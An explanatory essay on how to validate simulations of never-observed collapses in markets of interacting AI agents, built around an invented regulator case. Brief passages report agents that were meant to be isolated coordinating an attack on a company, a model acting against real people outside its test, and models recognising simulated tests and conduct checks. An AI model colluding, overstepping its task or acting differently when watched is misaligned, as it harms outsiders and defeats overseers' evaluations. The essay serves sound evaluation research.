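# Validating simulations of emergent failures that have never occurred

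## Simulated failures and the missing historical case

Validation, in simulation work, means gathering evidence that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. The usual method is to run the model on past cases and compare its output with what happened. Researchers who simulate groups of interacting AI systems often cannot do this, because their models produce large collapses, such as a market in which nobody will trade, that no real group of AI systems has yet produced. Other fields have faced the same difficulty. Engineers planning a nuclear waste store, for example, rely on models of how the rock will behave over a future that nobody can observe.

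These collapses are emergent interaction failures, in which a whole system breaks down because of how its parts interact, and testing any part alone would not reveal the problem. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, had one soon after it opened in 2000. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, explain that when the bridge moved, pedestrians began to walk in step and shift their weight from side to side to keep their balance, which made the movement worse. An engineer who studied one walker would have found nothing wrong, because the failure came from the feedback between the bridge's sway and the way people walked.

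### How an agent-based model works

An agent-based model simulates many individual actors, or agents, each following rules of behaviour. The behaviour of the whole arises from their interaction, not from a rule written for it. To model a market, the modeller gives each agent cash, shares and a rule for when to buy or sell, then adds a rule for how orders move the price. At each step, every agent applies its rule to the current price and places its order, and the program adds up the orders and works out a new price. Because one run may be a fluke, the modeller repeats it many times with different random events, then changes a single assumption and runs the whole set again.

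A great deal can hang on small details. Take a toy market of a hundred traders with one share each. Each trader sells once the price has fallen by a personal limit, and every sale lowers the price by a penny. Suppose the limits run 1p, 2p, 3p and so on up to 100p. A single sale by an outsider lowers the price by 1p, which sets off the first trader, whose sale takes the fall to 2p and sets off the second, until all hundred have sold and the price is down 101p. Now raise the third trader's limit from 3p to 4p. The fall reaches 3p, nobody has that limit, and the selling stops. The average limit has moved by a hundredth of a penny. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one does not.)

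Agents can also learn their behaviour. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trading agent by trial and error, rewarding one for exploiting price differences, one for manipulating prices and one for following the herd. The herd-followers produced the most frequent but shortest episodes of market stress, while the manipulators produced the fewest but most persistent.

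An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, set up to observe, decide and act over many steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a language model plus software that supplies tools, memory and a means of communication. According to the paper, LLM agents can handle more varied situations than scripted automation can, but they are often less predictable. In a simulation, an LLM agent may represent either an agent of the same kind, such as an AI trader that a bank might deploy, or a person.

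Either way, the modeller can no longer read the selling limit in the program, as they could read the 3p limit in the toy market. With an LLM agent, the modeller writes an instruction, such as to protect a fund from losses, and has to run the agent to find out how large a fall makes it sell. The answer may change with the wording of the instruction or from one run to the next. Reid and colleagues warn that a collection of safe agents "does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and they list six ways groups of LLM agents can fail. One is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar language models may react alike to the same input and share the same weaknesses. In the toy market, this would be like giving all hundred traders nearly the same limit. Another is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them.

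### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that the program does what its description says. In the toy market, this includes checking that a trader with a limit of 3p sells at 3p and not at 4p. Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output resembles observed data. A modeller might adjust the hundred limits until the simulated daily price moves look like real ones. Neither is validation, because a program can follow a wrong description perfectly, and someone with a hundred limits to adjust can match many price records.

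Weather forecasters can check their models against new weather every day. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes thinks such cases are rarer than people suppose. Her paper *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science* argues that successful prediction has mostly come in short-lived, repetitive systems with few measurable variables, and even there usually after scientists had corrected earlier predictions that failed. Modellers of a market collapse that has never happened have no repetitions to study and no failed predictions to learn from. They can still compare the simulation with ordinary trading days, but these may be of little help, because the two versions of the toy market are identical on a day when no outsider sells.

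### What is on record

Emergent interaction failures have occurred before. Carhart and colleagues describe eight infrastructure events that were at least partly of this kind, including a 2019 disruption to London rail services in which no component broke its own rules. They also found relatively few sources that document real events as emergent failures, but many that demonstrate such failures in hypothetical models.

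The record for AI systems is much thinner. The largest documented case dates from July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on one company. Together the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so this was a serious failure of interaction. But they all ran for a single developer, and nothing on the scale of a market stopped working. No public report up to early December 2026 describes a market, a power grid or a payment system that broke down because AI agents reacted to one another.

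Some events resemble the missing historical case without clearly qualifying. In November 2026 Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in rapid succession. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, judged the outages probably unconnected, and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, also reported more ordinary causes. The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour amid heavy automated trading, happened long before LLM agents existed.

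Finance so far has only warnings and models. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England cautioned in November that autonomous AI could amplify price swings. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on AI speculators that could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. Outside finance, Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects strange failures that have not yet occurred, as companies hand the running of their software to AI agents.

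One reason for the gap is that few AI agents yet trade on their own. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, received complete responses from about 100 firms. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 80% of the survey's respondents had deployed AI agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The share of trading done by AI is probably small, but the survey cannot measure it because it relied on firms' own reports and counted firms rather than trades.

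An empty record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Carhart and colleagues point out that investigators tend to search for a root cause or triggering event, then describe the failure as a simple chain of events. A modest interaction failure among AI agents could therefore be recorded as a series of unrelated faults, though a market-wide seizure would be harder to overlook.

### Why agreement with data falls short of proof

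Even a rich record would not prove a model right. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the classic statement of this point in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, concluding that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. By verification they meant establishing that a model is true, which goes far beyond checking a program, and they objected that modellers used "validation" to suggest that a model represents reality accurately.

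Their argument begins with the example of an author who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but a colleague finds that she has gone out. Her promise looks false until the colleague learns that her mother has died. The promise was incomplete because it left out everything else that might happen. A prediction follows strictly from its premises only in a closed system, where nothing outside the premises can interfere, and natural systems are never closed. Models of natural systems rest on incomplete measurements, average over fine detail and leave things out.

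In her separate essay, Oreskes distinguishes openness in how the modeller frames the problem, in the equations, and in the numbers chosen to represent the system. For a market, examples might be, respectively, the decision to ignore the banks that lend to traders, the rule that turns orders into prices, and the limits at which traders sell. A market is, if anything, more open than the groundwater systems Oreskes and colleagues had in mind, since traders can read a forecast and change what they do. The 1994 paper extends the argument to many economic and artificial intelligence models.

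Different mechanisms can also reproduce the same observations equally well, which modellers call equifinality, and two mistaken assumptions can cancel each other out and make a faulty model look correct. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, describe an experiment by the nineteenth-century Swiss geologist Alphonse Favre, who laid clay on stretched rubber, released the rubber and got structures that resembled mountains. He took this as support for the theory that mountains form because the Earth is shrinking. Geologists have since abandoned that theory, even though his model produced mountain-like structures. Bokulich and Oreskes class the model as a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows one way something could happen. A simulated market collapse also starts out as a how-possibly explanation.

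A modeller who declares a model true because its output matches the data commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose an author says she will stay home and work on her paper if it rains, and a colleague finds her at home working on it. The colleague cannot conclude that it is raining, since the author may have decided to work on a sunny day. More numerous and varied matches make it more probable that the model is sound, but they never fully confirm it.

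Experience with groundwater models suggests that the worry is practical. Hydrologists have taken models once considered validated and compared their predictions with what later happened. In a review of five such studies, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. The sample is small and aquifers differ from markets, but the usual reasons for failure would apply to both. Either the modellers had misunderstood the system, or it changed in a way they had not foreseen. In several cases they had calibrated the model on a short record that missed much of the natural range of conditions. Price data from a market of mostly human traders would likewise miss much of what could happen in a market of mostly AI traders.

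A more realistic model is not necessarily easier to validate. Oreskes describes a complexity paradox: the more processes a modeller includes to resemble the real system, the harder it becomes to tell whether a test of the model means anything. A simulated trader that reads the news and gives reasons for its trades looks far more lifelike than one with a limit of 3p, but it also has far more parts that could contain an undetected error.

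Defenders of validation reply that they never wanted proof, only a model good enough for a particular job. Oreskes and colleagues quote several of them, including the hydrologist G. de Marsily and two co-authors, who would be content with "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues call that position honest, but they challenge others who argue similarly to say who decides what is good enough. The question is fair, and answering it is a large part of a regulator's work, but it does not rule out a model meeting a standard once someone has set one. Partial confirmation can be enough for a limited use, and the 1994 argument does not refute validation in this weaker sense.

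### An invented market

In a hypothetical case, a research team shows a financial regulator a simulation of a single share market with 1,000 traders, some of them LLM agents and the rest stand-ins for people. The team has calibrated it to ten years of prices from a period when AI agents handled almost no trading. The team then raises the AI share of trading in steps and simulates a sudden large sale at each one. Up to a share of 40%, prices dip and recover. Above 40%, buyers withdraw and trading stops. The team wants the regulator to cap the AI share.

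The regulator could make either of two errors. In a false alarm, the seizure is an artifact of the simulation, and the cap deprives traders of a useful technology without preventing anything. In a missed failure, the team has identified the right mechanism, but the regulator dismisses it because it has no precedent, and the real market seizes up as the AI share rises. A missed failure would be obvious when it happened, but a false alarm might never be discovered, because the market would keep working under the cap whether the cap had prevented a seizure or there had never been any danger of one.

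## Stating what the simulation is supposed to show

Before the regulator in the invented case can judge the simulation, the research team has to say what it is claiming. "AI trading could destabilise the market" is too vague, because almost any evidence is compatible with it. The team could mean at least four things, each harder to support than the one before:

- Possibility: the market could seize up after a large sale if AI agents handled enough of the trading.
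- Mechanism: with a high AI share and no pause in trading, a large sale would freeze the market because agents built on similar language models would all stop buying at once.
- Comparison: a cap on AI trading would prevent more seizures than an automatic pause in trading would.
- Forecast: the market will seize up once the AI share passes 40%, or will do so about once every 25 years.

### What each claim needs, and what would refute it

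A possibility claim requires the least evidence. The team needs one run in which the market collapses and trading stops, and a check that nothing in the run contradicts what people already know about markets. A critic can refute the claim by showing that the collapse depends on a false assumption, for example that the simulated exchange lacks a rule that the real exchange has and that would have kept trading going. Years without a collapse would not refute the claim, because a possible event may never happen.

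The team can test the mechanism claim without a real crash, but it has to run two tests. The first is to remove the supposed cause from the simulation, say by building the agents on several unrelated language models so that they stop reacting alike, and check that the seizure disappears. The second is to check that real AI agents behave as the simulated ones do. The team can do this by showing the same price fall to trading agents that firms actually use and counting how many stop buying. The claim fails if the seizure still occurs without its supposed cause, or if the real agents respond differently from one another.

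The comparison claim can hold even if the simulation gets a good deal wrong. Suppose the simulation makes every seizure last twice as long as it really would. The cap may still beat the pause, because the error affects both. *From Model Validation to Epistemic Assurance in Disaster Simulations* (Costa, Cremen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that ranks recovery policies consistently even though its estimates of recovery time vary widely. But errors do not always cancel. If real agents calm down faster during a pause than simulated ones do, the simulation will understate the benefit of the pause and leave its estimate for the cap unchanged. A reasonable alternative version of the model in which the pause works better than the cap would refute the claim, unless the team had grounds for rejecting that version.

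A forecast needs the numbers themselves to be right, and the best evidence would be earlier forecasts that came true in similar conditions. The 40% forecast would fail if the AI share reached 50%, a sale of the stated size occurred and trading continued. A forecast of frequency is much harder to refute. If the chance of a seizure were 1 in 25 each year, the chance of seeing none in the first ten years would be 0.96¹⁰, or about two in three, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

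The invented team has shown at most that the failure is possible, and perhaps identified a candidate mechanism. Yet it wants a cap, which must be set at a specific number, and a regulator who chooses 40% rather than 20% or 70% is relying on a forecast.

### Adequate for which purpose?

The same simulation can be good enough for one of these claims and useless for another. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2024) describes several ways to define a good model, such as an accurate and complete representation of its subject or one that is fit for a purpose. Parker favours the adequacy-for-purpose view, which holds that a model is adequate if people who use it in a given way, in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve their purpose.

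Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might use a model to predict whether a storm surge will pass a dangerous height within 48 hours. Calling the model adequate means that these forecasters, following their usual procedure in a climate like today's, will nearly always get the answer right. The model might be inadequate for a novice, or for the same forecasters in a much warmer climate. Testing adequacy therefore means testing a claim about how the model is used. It doesn't require showing that the model is true, which Oreskes and colleagues had argued was impossible. In the invented case the regulator is also a user, so a simulation that its builders interpret sensibly may still be inadequate for officials who read 40% off a chart as a safe limit.

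Simulation engineers have long held a similar position. *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models* (Sargent, 1996) defines a model as operationally valid if its output is accurate enough for its purpose across the whole range of its intended conditions. Anyone who wants to answer several questions with one model has to validate it for each. The invented simulation might reproduce price dips well when AI agents do 2% of the trading but badly at 45%, the region that matters for the cap.

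How a modeller validates a simulation depends on whether anyone can observe the real system. If so, the modeller compares its behaviour with the model's, usually under at least two sets of conditions. If not, Sargent lists only two options, exploring the model's behaviour and comparing it with other models, and he warns that high confidence is usually unattainable without data on the system's behaviour. A market with 45% AI trading falls into the second category because nobody can currently observe one.

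Troost, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *How to keep it adequate*, offer a twelve-step protocol for agent-based models. They treat validation as support for the premises of an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If a simulation meets conditions U and gives result R, then conclusion Z follows.
2. This simulation gives result R and meets conditions U.
3. Therefore Z.

Running a simulation shows what result it produces. Validating it means showing that it meets the requirements for drawing a particular conclusion from that result, and those requirements depend on the conclusion. Suppose a simulated market seizes up when the share of AI agents rises above 40%. To conclude that a real market would seize up at that share, we have to show that the simulation reliably predicts markets full of AI agents, and ten years of prices from a market with almost none cannot establish that. The requirements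 are far easier to meet if the conclusion is only that such a seizure is possible.

The protocol starts with the research question and what people know about the system. It then covers choosing a model and methods for fitting it to data. The last step is to check whether the conclusion holds despite the remaining uncertainty. Early on, the modeller has to state what kind of accuracy the question requires. A temperature forecast for people deciding what to wear should be within two degrees in either direction. In a study of poverty, wrongly classing poor households as coping may be worse than the reverse. In a comparison of policies, errors are acceptable if they do not change the ranking.

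Troost and colleagues illustrate the approach with a hypothetical model of farmers facing climate change. The simulated farmers foresee every change in weather and prices, make the best possible decisions and help any neighbour in trouble. Real farmers fall short of this, so the model would overestimate their incomes and fail an ordinary comparison with data. But if even these ideal farmers go hungry, real ones are even more likely to, so the conclusion that they need help still holds. If the ideal farmers do well, the model doesn't show whether real ones would. The argument assumes that the model calculates the best achievable outcome. This assumption needs checking, and a real farmer who did better than the model would be evidence against it.

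The invented team could argue in the same way by giving its market patient human buyers, plenty of cash, and AI agents slower to sell than any in use, all of which should make a seizure less likely. A seizure under those conditions would be more convincing than one under neutral conditions. But it is hard to know whether an assumption makes a seizure more or less likely. Extra cash might steady the agents, or it might let them build up larger holdings that they later sell all at once.

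### Models that support only possibilities

Some philosophers think the weakest claim is often the only one a model of a complex system can support. Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav have argued this about climate models. Katzav says in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that scientists typically have no reliable way to tell what a model's past successes imply about its uncertain predictions. To work that out, they would need a quantitative understanding of the climate, which they get mainly from the models.

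One of his examples is the possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a large system of ocean currents. Around 2010, leading models could produce a collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. Nobody could work out how far this flaw distorted the models' predictions. A probability from them would have been unreliable, but ignoring the danger would also have been irresponsible.

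Katzav separates events that scientists know to be rare from events that may be impossible. Scientists can assign a low probability to a supervolcanic eruption this century because they know such eruptions are rare. They do not yet know whether unstable ice cliffs in Antarctica could add substantially to sea level by 2100, so assigning that outcome a low probability would hide their ignorance. A market seizure caused by AI agents is more like the ice-cliff case, because scientists do not yet know whether it could happen.

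Possibility can be measured on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). The value of "A or B" is the larger of the two values: Π(A ∪ B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)). Probabilities of events that cannot happen together would be added instead. Possibility values don't add up, so if ten models all produce a seizure, it is still no more than fully possible. This is deliberate, since ten teams may have made the same mistake.

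Katzav calls a simulation result "possible" only if nobody knows it to be false and it fits at least approximate knowledge of the basic way things are. Betz is stricter and requires consistency with everything we know. Models contain assumptions that everyone knows to be false, so it is unclear why their results should count even as possible. The invented team therefore has to argue that its simplifications, such as using language models in place of people, did not cause the seizure. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, recommends a richer vocabulary than "possible", and he has since distinguished possibilities that scientists have verified from those that somebody has merely articulated. The seizure belongs to the second group until the team makes its argument.

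Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that this approach understates what scientists know. Although a probability may claim too much, a bare possibility leaves out what the model shows about which outcomes are more likely and where the outer limits lie. He cites evidence that climate models dating back to the 1970s predicted well how temperature would respond to greenhouse gases. Katzav answers that success with global temperature is irrelevant when the concern is Atlantic currents.

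Dethier wants scientists to decide case by case, and the case of AI traders looks worse than that of the climate because climate models have a record of successful prediction, while simulations of markets dominated by AI agents have none. A possibilistic reading therefore suits the market simulations better, but a regulator who knows only that disaster is possible with or without the cap has no reason to prefer either policy. The cap might cause a disaster by, for instance, pushing AI traders onto a less supervised exchange. The team could help by supplying good evidence for a mechanism or a comparison, which wouldn't require putting a probability on the seizure.

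### How a possibility comes to be read as a forecast

Readers often mistake a possibility for a forecast. In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that described itself at the start as "a scenario, not a prediction". It was written as a memo from June 2028, after AI agents had replaced much of the white-collar workforce, with US unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index down 38%. The day after it was published, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) called the essay the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that the week's dip may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

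Journalists also confused the scenario with a forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, introduces the essay as financial fiction but a few paragraphs later writes that Citrini "predicts" a bloodbath in private credit. The article reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. That is a fair reply to a forecast of imminent job losses, but it is little evidence against the claim that such a crisis is possible. Citadel's other main argument was more relevant to that claim because it challenged the mechanism Citrini had described, a spiral of layoffs with no natural brake. Citadel argued that if firms rushed to replace workers with AI, the cost of computing would rise until replacing them stopped being worthwhile.

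The Citrini figures did not come from a simulation. Simulations make the same mistake even easier, partly because modellers often say that a model "predicts" a result when they mean only that the program produces it. Readers may also mistake the share of runs that fail for a real probability. If the invented market seizes up in 90 of 100 runs at a 45% AI share, 90% is only the share of runs that ended badly under the team's assumptions, not the chance of a real seizure. Other reasonable assumptions might bring it down to 10%.

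### Fixing the criteria before the runs

The team also has to define a seizure. Suppose trading in the invented simulation stops for at least a minute once the AI share passes 25%, for at least ten minutes once it passes 40%, and never for as long as an hour. A team that chooses its definition after seeing these results can report a threshold of 25%, 40%, or no threshold.

The team can also choose what to measure, such as the number of trades, the gap between buying and selling prices, or the orders left unfilled. If it tries 20 independent combinations of definition and measure, and each has a 5% chance of producing a striking threshold by luck, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

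Sargent recommends that modellers and users agree on the basic tests before anyone builds the model, and set the required accuracy then or very soon afterwards. For the invented market, they might define a seizure as ten minutes without a trade while people still want to sell, and fix the size of the sale that triggers it. They would also list the results that would disprove each claim. If the same sale freezes the market without any AI agents in it, AI trading is not the cause. If agents built on unrelated language models freeze it just as readily, the team has the wrong mechanism.

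Simulations are useful partly because they reveal failures nobody has thought of, which a team cannot define in advance. So the team can explore first, then write down its definition of the failure and the results that would refute its claim, and run the simulation again. The new runs should vary the agents and the market rules as well as the random events, because changing the random events alone will not expose a false assumption that every run shares.

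The two sides should also settle which error they fear more. Sargent calls the chance of accepting an invalid model the model user's risk, and the chance of rejecting a valid one the model builder's risk. For the regulator, accepting an invalid simulation means a false alarm, and rejecting a valid one may mean a missed failure. Sargent insists on keeping the user's risk small, but with a fixed amount of evidence that raises the builder's risk, which is a bad trade-off for a regulator who mainly fears a collapse. The starting presumption also matters, because the statistical tests he describes treat a model as valid until the data show otherwise. An inaccurate model will probably pass if there are few observations, and any model of a market full of AI agents would pass because no such market has been observed.

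Costa and colleagues want modellers to publish a statement with each model, naming the decision the model serves, the conclusions it supports and the uses it does not support. The invented team might list "the market could seize up" as supported and "the safe limit is 40%" as unsupported. Costa and colleagues admit that a modeller could satisfy their framework on paper by defining the purpose or the criteria narrowly enough. For example, a team would almost certainly succeed if its only criterion were that the simulation produce a ten-minute stoppage at some AI share, after a sale of any size. The regulator should therefore help write the criteria, preferably with advice from somebody who expects the simulation to be wrong.

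## Checking the program and the simulated agents

Once the claim and the criteria are written down, the regulator can start by checking whether the program does what the research team says it does and whether the simulated traders behave like the traders they represent. Neither check needs a record of past failures. Failing either one would be reason enough to send the simulation back, though passing both would not show that a real market is going to seize up.

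### Cases with known answers

The simplest way to verify a program is to run it on a case already solved by hand, such as the toy market of a hundred traders. The price should fall by exactly 101p with the original limits, and by 3p once the third trader's limit is raised to 4p. If the program reports 100p in the first case, it has probably left out the outsider's own sale. If every trader sells in the second case, traders may be selling a penny too early.

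For larger markets, the team can use statistics to calculate the answer. Suppose 1,000 agents make errors of the same typical size, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error, divided by the variance of one agent's error, is ρ + (1 − ρ)/1,000. This ratio is 0.3007 when ρ = 0.3 and 0.001 when the errors are independent. If the team has set the correlation to 0.3 and the program returns 0.001, the agents are not sharing whatever was supposed to correlate their errors.

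Nobody can check every case. *Validating Agent-Based Models of Large Networked Systems* (Adiga, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) represents such models as networks in which each agent is in state 0 or 1, so n agents have 2ⁿ possible configurations. For 1,000 traders who are either selling or not, that is about 10³⁰¹. The team should concentrate on the configurations where the claimed failure happens, because ordinary simulated days rarely run the code that handles them. It should find out what the program does when nobody wants to buy, when the price gets close to zero, or when an agent runs out of cash.

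LLM agents bring a further source of error, because the program has to turn their text into orders. If an agent in the invented market responds to a crash with a paragraph of analysis but no order in the required format, and the program records this as "no order", the output will show a buyer withdrawing. A long crash might also produce more text than the language model can take in at once, and agents would then drop out during the crash for a purely technical reason. The team can rule out both errors by counting agents that declined to trade separately from those that gave no usable answer.

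### The program's clock

The modeller also has to decide who acts when. Suppose ten traders all think a share is worth 100p. Each buys one share if the price is lower and sells one if it is higher, and each trade moves the price by a penny. The price starts at 97p. If the traders act in turn, three of them buy, the price reaches 100p and trading stops. If the program lets all ten act at once on the same price, all ten buy and the price jumps to 107p. Then all ten sell and it returns to 97p. The price keeps swinging by 10p forever, only because the program has the traders act simultaneously.

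Something similar happened to a well-known result about cooperation. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a grid who repeatedly chose to cooperate or cheat, and found that cooperators could survive in shifting clusters. A year later Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance had the players update their choices at different times instead of all at once, and cheaters took over the grid. Nowak, May and a colleague replied that cooperation does survive staggered updating under other settings, so part of the original conclusion still held.

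The right timing for a simulated market depends partly on how real markets work. Exchanges generally process orders one by one, which is a reason to have simulated agents act in turn. But AI agents that read the same price feed and take the same two seconds to respond would act nearly together. The team should measure how long real agents take to respond, then shorten the time step and shuffle the order in which simulated agents act. If a market seizure disappears when the team halves the time step, it is probably an artifact of the simulation.

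### Writing the program twice

A programmer who has misread the model's description will probably misread it again when writing the tests. A second team can catch such mistakes by building the model independently. The field's history suggests that this is worth doing. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) note in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that attempts to replicate agent-based models almost never succeeded, and that some published findings turned out to be software bugs.

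Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod, Joshua Epstein and Michael Cohen published the standard example of such a comparison in 1996. Axelrod had built a model of how culture spreads, in which more similar neighbours interact more often and each interaction makes them more alike. Epstein and Axtell had a much richer simulation called Sugarscape, with migration, trade and combat. The four researchers modified Sugarscape to see whether it could reproduce Axelrod's results, a process they called alignment or docking.

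They also had to decide what counts as the same result. The strictest standard is numerical identity, which two programs can't meet if they draw different random numbers. Distributional equivalence means that the two sets of results are statistically indistinguishable over many runs. Relational equivalence means only that both models show the same relationship, for example that one quantity rises with another. In two simulations of the invented market, trading could seize up more often as the AI share rises, which would make them relationally equivalent. But the threshold could still be 25% in one and 60% in the other. Relational equivalence might therefore be enough to support a claim about the mechanism, but not a 40% cap on the AI share.

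Writing the program twice catches coding errors and gaps in the description, but not a false assumption in it.

### "Validating" a theory in its own simulation

Some authors use the word "validate" for work that stays entirely inside the model. For example, in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both economists in the US Federal Reserve system, show mathematically that when many agents depend on one underlying AI model, some of the risk remains no matter how many agents there are. In a section headed "validating the phenomena", they then look for such effects, including the loss of diversification, in their own simulation model.

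Such an exercise can establish that the program agrees with the mathematics, which is verification. In the correlated-errors example above, a program that returns 0.3007 has the formula right, but that is not evidence about whether the errors of real AI agents have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.03. At 0.03, the risk that diversification cannot remove would be a tenth as large. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and call calibration to real deployments the central open problem. A regulator who reads only that somebody has validated the effects could easily miss this, and should ask what the authors compared them with.

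### Stand-ins

Whether the agents are realistic is a separate question. How to check depends on whether they are the AI models that firms deploy or stand-ins for something else, usually people.

A modeller can check a rule-based stand-in by comparing its rule with recorded behaviour. Adiga and colleagues describe a word game in which online players had five minutes to form words from their own letters and from letters they requested from their neighbours in a network. The researchers recorded five types of action and fitted a statistical rule for what a player does next. They then simulated the games and compared the simulated and real counts of each type of action. Their rule matched the real counts more closely than a simpler rule did for all five types. They had derived the rule from these same experiments, so this was an easier test than predicting new games, and they acknowledge that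 other rules might do just as well. The comparison is still a useful check on the agents, and a market team could do the same by paying human traders to play in a simulated exchange.

Language models are harder to check because their output so easily looks right. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025, preprint version) reviews how researchers validate simulations in which language models play people. It covers 35 studies in which several LLM agents interact and are meant to reproduce human social behaviour, found through a database search in March 2025 and reference lists. Of these, 15 relied entirely on subjective validation, and 22 used it as their only primary method. Often, the researchers, paid online workers or another language model judged whether the behaviour was believable. None of the studies ran the sensitivity analysis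 that the reviewers thought necessary, and most drew their conclusions from a single run.

One person did all the classifying, and the search ended in early 2025, so the exact counts deserve some caution. They also cover only simulations of people, because the review left out studies of AI agents completing tasks.

More worryingly, the studies with hard data often tested the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg point out that researchers who simulate social media usually want to know how a platform's design changes behaviour, yet they tend to check whether the simulated posts resemble real ones. The behaviour depends on when and how users react to each other. Similarly, a simulated trader could write commentary that any dealer would take for a colleague's, yet sell after a 2% fall when the real dealer would wait for 10%.

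Some evidence suggests that language models react differently from people. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit that reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike leads others to follow, but the effect was stronger among the LLM agents than among people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also cites evidence that language models lack behavioural diversity. In a market, agents that herd too readily and differ too little would make a seizure more likely.

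This is a serious problem for the invented team. If language models also play the human traders, every trader in the simulation is a language model. Raising the nominal AI share from 20% to 40% then only changes the instructions, and perhaps the tools, that some of them receive. The 40% threshold could therefore reflect a difference between two kinds of prompt rather than between people and AI.

Using language models sparingly can reduce the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the companies, regulators and funders that respond to published tests of AI systems. Language models make the institutions' strategic choices, while fixed rules govern the consumers and the market. The researchers can replace the language models with simple rules and check whether the results support the same conclusions. If they do, the conclusions probably don't depend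 on a quirk of the language model, but both versions use the same market rules, so mistakes in those rules could affect both. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

### The deployed models themselves

Much of this difficulty goes away if the simulation contains the same AI models that firms use. The team can then observe how an AI trader reacts to a falling price, so it does not need a theory of that reaction. If the trader behaves strangely, that behaviour may be what the regulator needs to know about.

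A model is only one part of a deployed agent. A firm may run a newer version of the model than the simulation uses, and even a change in prompt layout can alter what a model does. The firm's agent may also have features the simulated one lacks, such as a tool that checks its exposure before each trade or a memory of last month's losses. A bank's agent might trade for months, while a simulated one restarts every afternoon with no history, so the simulation would miss any tendency that builds up slowly.

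Language models' training data also includes accounts of past crises. If the team replays the 2010 flash crash, an agent that recognises the date or the price pattern may buy because its training data describes how prices soon recovered. Removing names and dates and rescaling the prices makes this less likely, and the team can ask the model afterwards to identify the event. Larooij and Törnberg similarly point out that a pattern that seems to emerge from a simulation may be one that the model learned from the scientific literature during training. They also warn that language models can behave erratically in settings unlike anything in their training data, which is a particular problem for simulations of unprecedented events.

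How much either problem matters depends on what the agent represents. If a deployed trading agent would act on what it has read about 2008, or become erratic in an unprecedented crash, the simulation should reproduce that behavior. Both behaviors are errors when the same model represents a human pension fund manager.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, encountered this problem when it reconstructed a July 2026 incident in which a model had acted against real people outside its assigned test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted several models from an edited summary of the original run, while a simulator without internet access generated the responses from websites and tools.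 They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

The institute also ran eight models through a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and below 10% for each of the other six.

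Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's suspicion that its surroundings are fake from its suspicion that someone is checking its conduct. The first may lead the model to do things it would not do in the real world, so that the test overstates the danger, while the second may make it behave unusually well, so that the test understates the danger. Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a conduct test 45% of the time. It is hard to know which figure to believe, because the written reasoning may leave out much of what influences a model, or the question may have prompted the suspicion.

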